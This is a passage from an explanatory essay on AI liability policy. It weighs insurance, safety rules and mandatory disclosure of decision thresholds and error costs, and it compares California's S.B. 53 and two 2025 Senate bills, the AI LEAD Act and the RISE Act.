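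Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that greater liability would work through insurers for risks like these, which are at least as hard to price as the risk of cyberattacks. Many companies also depend on the same few AI models, so one failure could produce claims from all of them at once. Insurers may respond by offering only small policies, and developers may ignore the risk those policies don't cover.

That objection is strongest against Weil's suggestion of compulsory insurance. A developer with tens of billions of dollars could respond to the threat of punitive damages without an insurer. But it would still have to predict what a jury would decide, with no record of such awards to guide it.

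### When liability gives no useful signal

Some harms appear too late or are too hard to trace for changes in damages to help. Liability also gives companies too little reason to do safety research that benefits their competitors, as a supporter of liability concedes in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI. Governments can pay for that research directly.

They can also set safety rules. California's restriction on Waymo's freeway driving shows that a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. A rule can also protect people who would never sue, and everyone can know in advance what it requires. Weil's main criticism is that regulators understand advanced AI less well than its developers do, so some rules will be too strict and others too weak. A company may also meet a numerical rule without reducing harm, as the four-fifths guideline shows. Rules can also arrive late. According to Stanciuc,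 the EU has weakened its AI Act and delayed a central part of it.

Disclosure is a less intrusive option. A regulator could require each company to file

- the thresholds it uses, and who can change them;
- the cost it assigns to each kind of error, if it assigns one;
- the measured rate of each error, for each affected group;
- the date of every change, and the reason for it.

In the cancer-screening example, a threshold of 0.1% implies that a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Doctors and patients who thought a miss was about 50 times as bad could then challenge the hospital, even if nobody had sued. The same records would help a court choose a damages multiplier.

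A company might respond by filing a ratio that looks acceptable and moving its real priorities into the training loss, or by never calculating the cost of an error. It has reason to fear disclosure, since jurors have punished companies for comparing lives with money in writing. A law could reduce that fear by barring plaintiffs from using the filing as proof of callousness, while letting them use evidence of what the system did. Regulators would still need to test the system, because a filing may not match the software.

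In 2024, California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, which focused on liability. A year later he signed S.B. 53, which requires the largest AI developers to report on risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff support this shift to disclosure because better data would help insurers as well as regulators. They argue that governments should have begun requiring companies to report cyberattacks 20 years earlier, instead of expecting insurers to collect the data. But S.B. 53 caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage, so the penalty alone gives a large developer little reason to be candid.

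### Bills in Congress

Two Senate bills introduced in 2025 would change AI liability in opposite directions.

| Bill | Main change | Likely effect on the liability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Treats AI systems as products and lets individuals, groups and attorneys general sue in federal court | Raises it for developers, because more claims could be brought and succeed |
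| RISE Act (Lummis) | Protects developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish specified technical information | Lowers it for developers and leaves more of the loss with the professionals |

The RISE Act would protect AI developers from some liability in exchange for disclosure. That could be a good exchange if the published information helped doctors recognize when the software was likely to be wrong. If it didn't, doctors would be responsible for a threshold that only the developer could change. An auditor could test whether the information helps by giving it to doctors and checking whether they catch more of the software's errors than they would without it.

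Neither bill would do much for people who don't know that software harmed them, unless an attorney general sued under the AI LEAD Act. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
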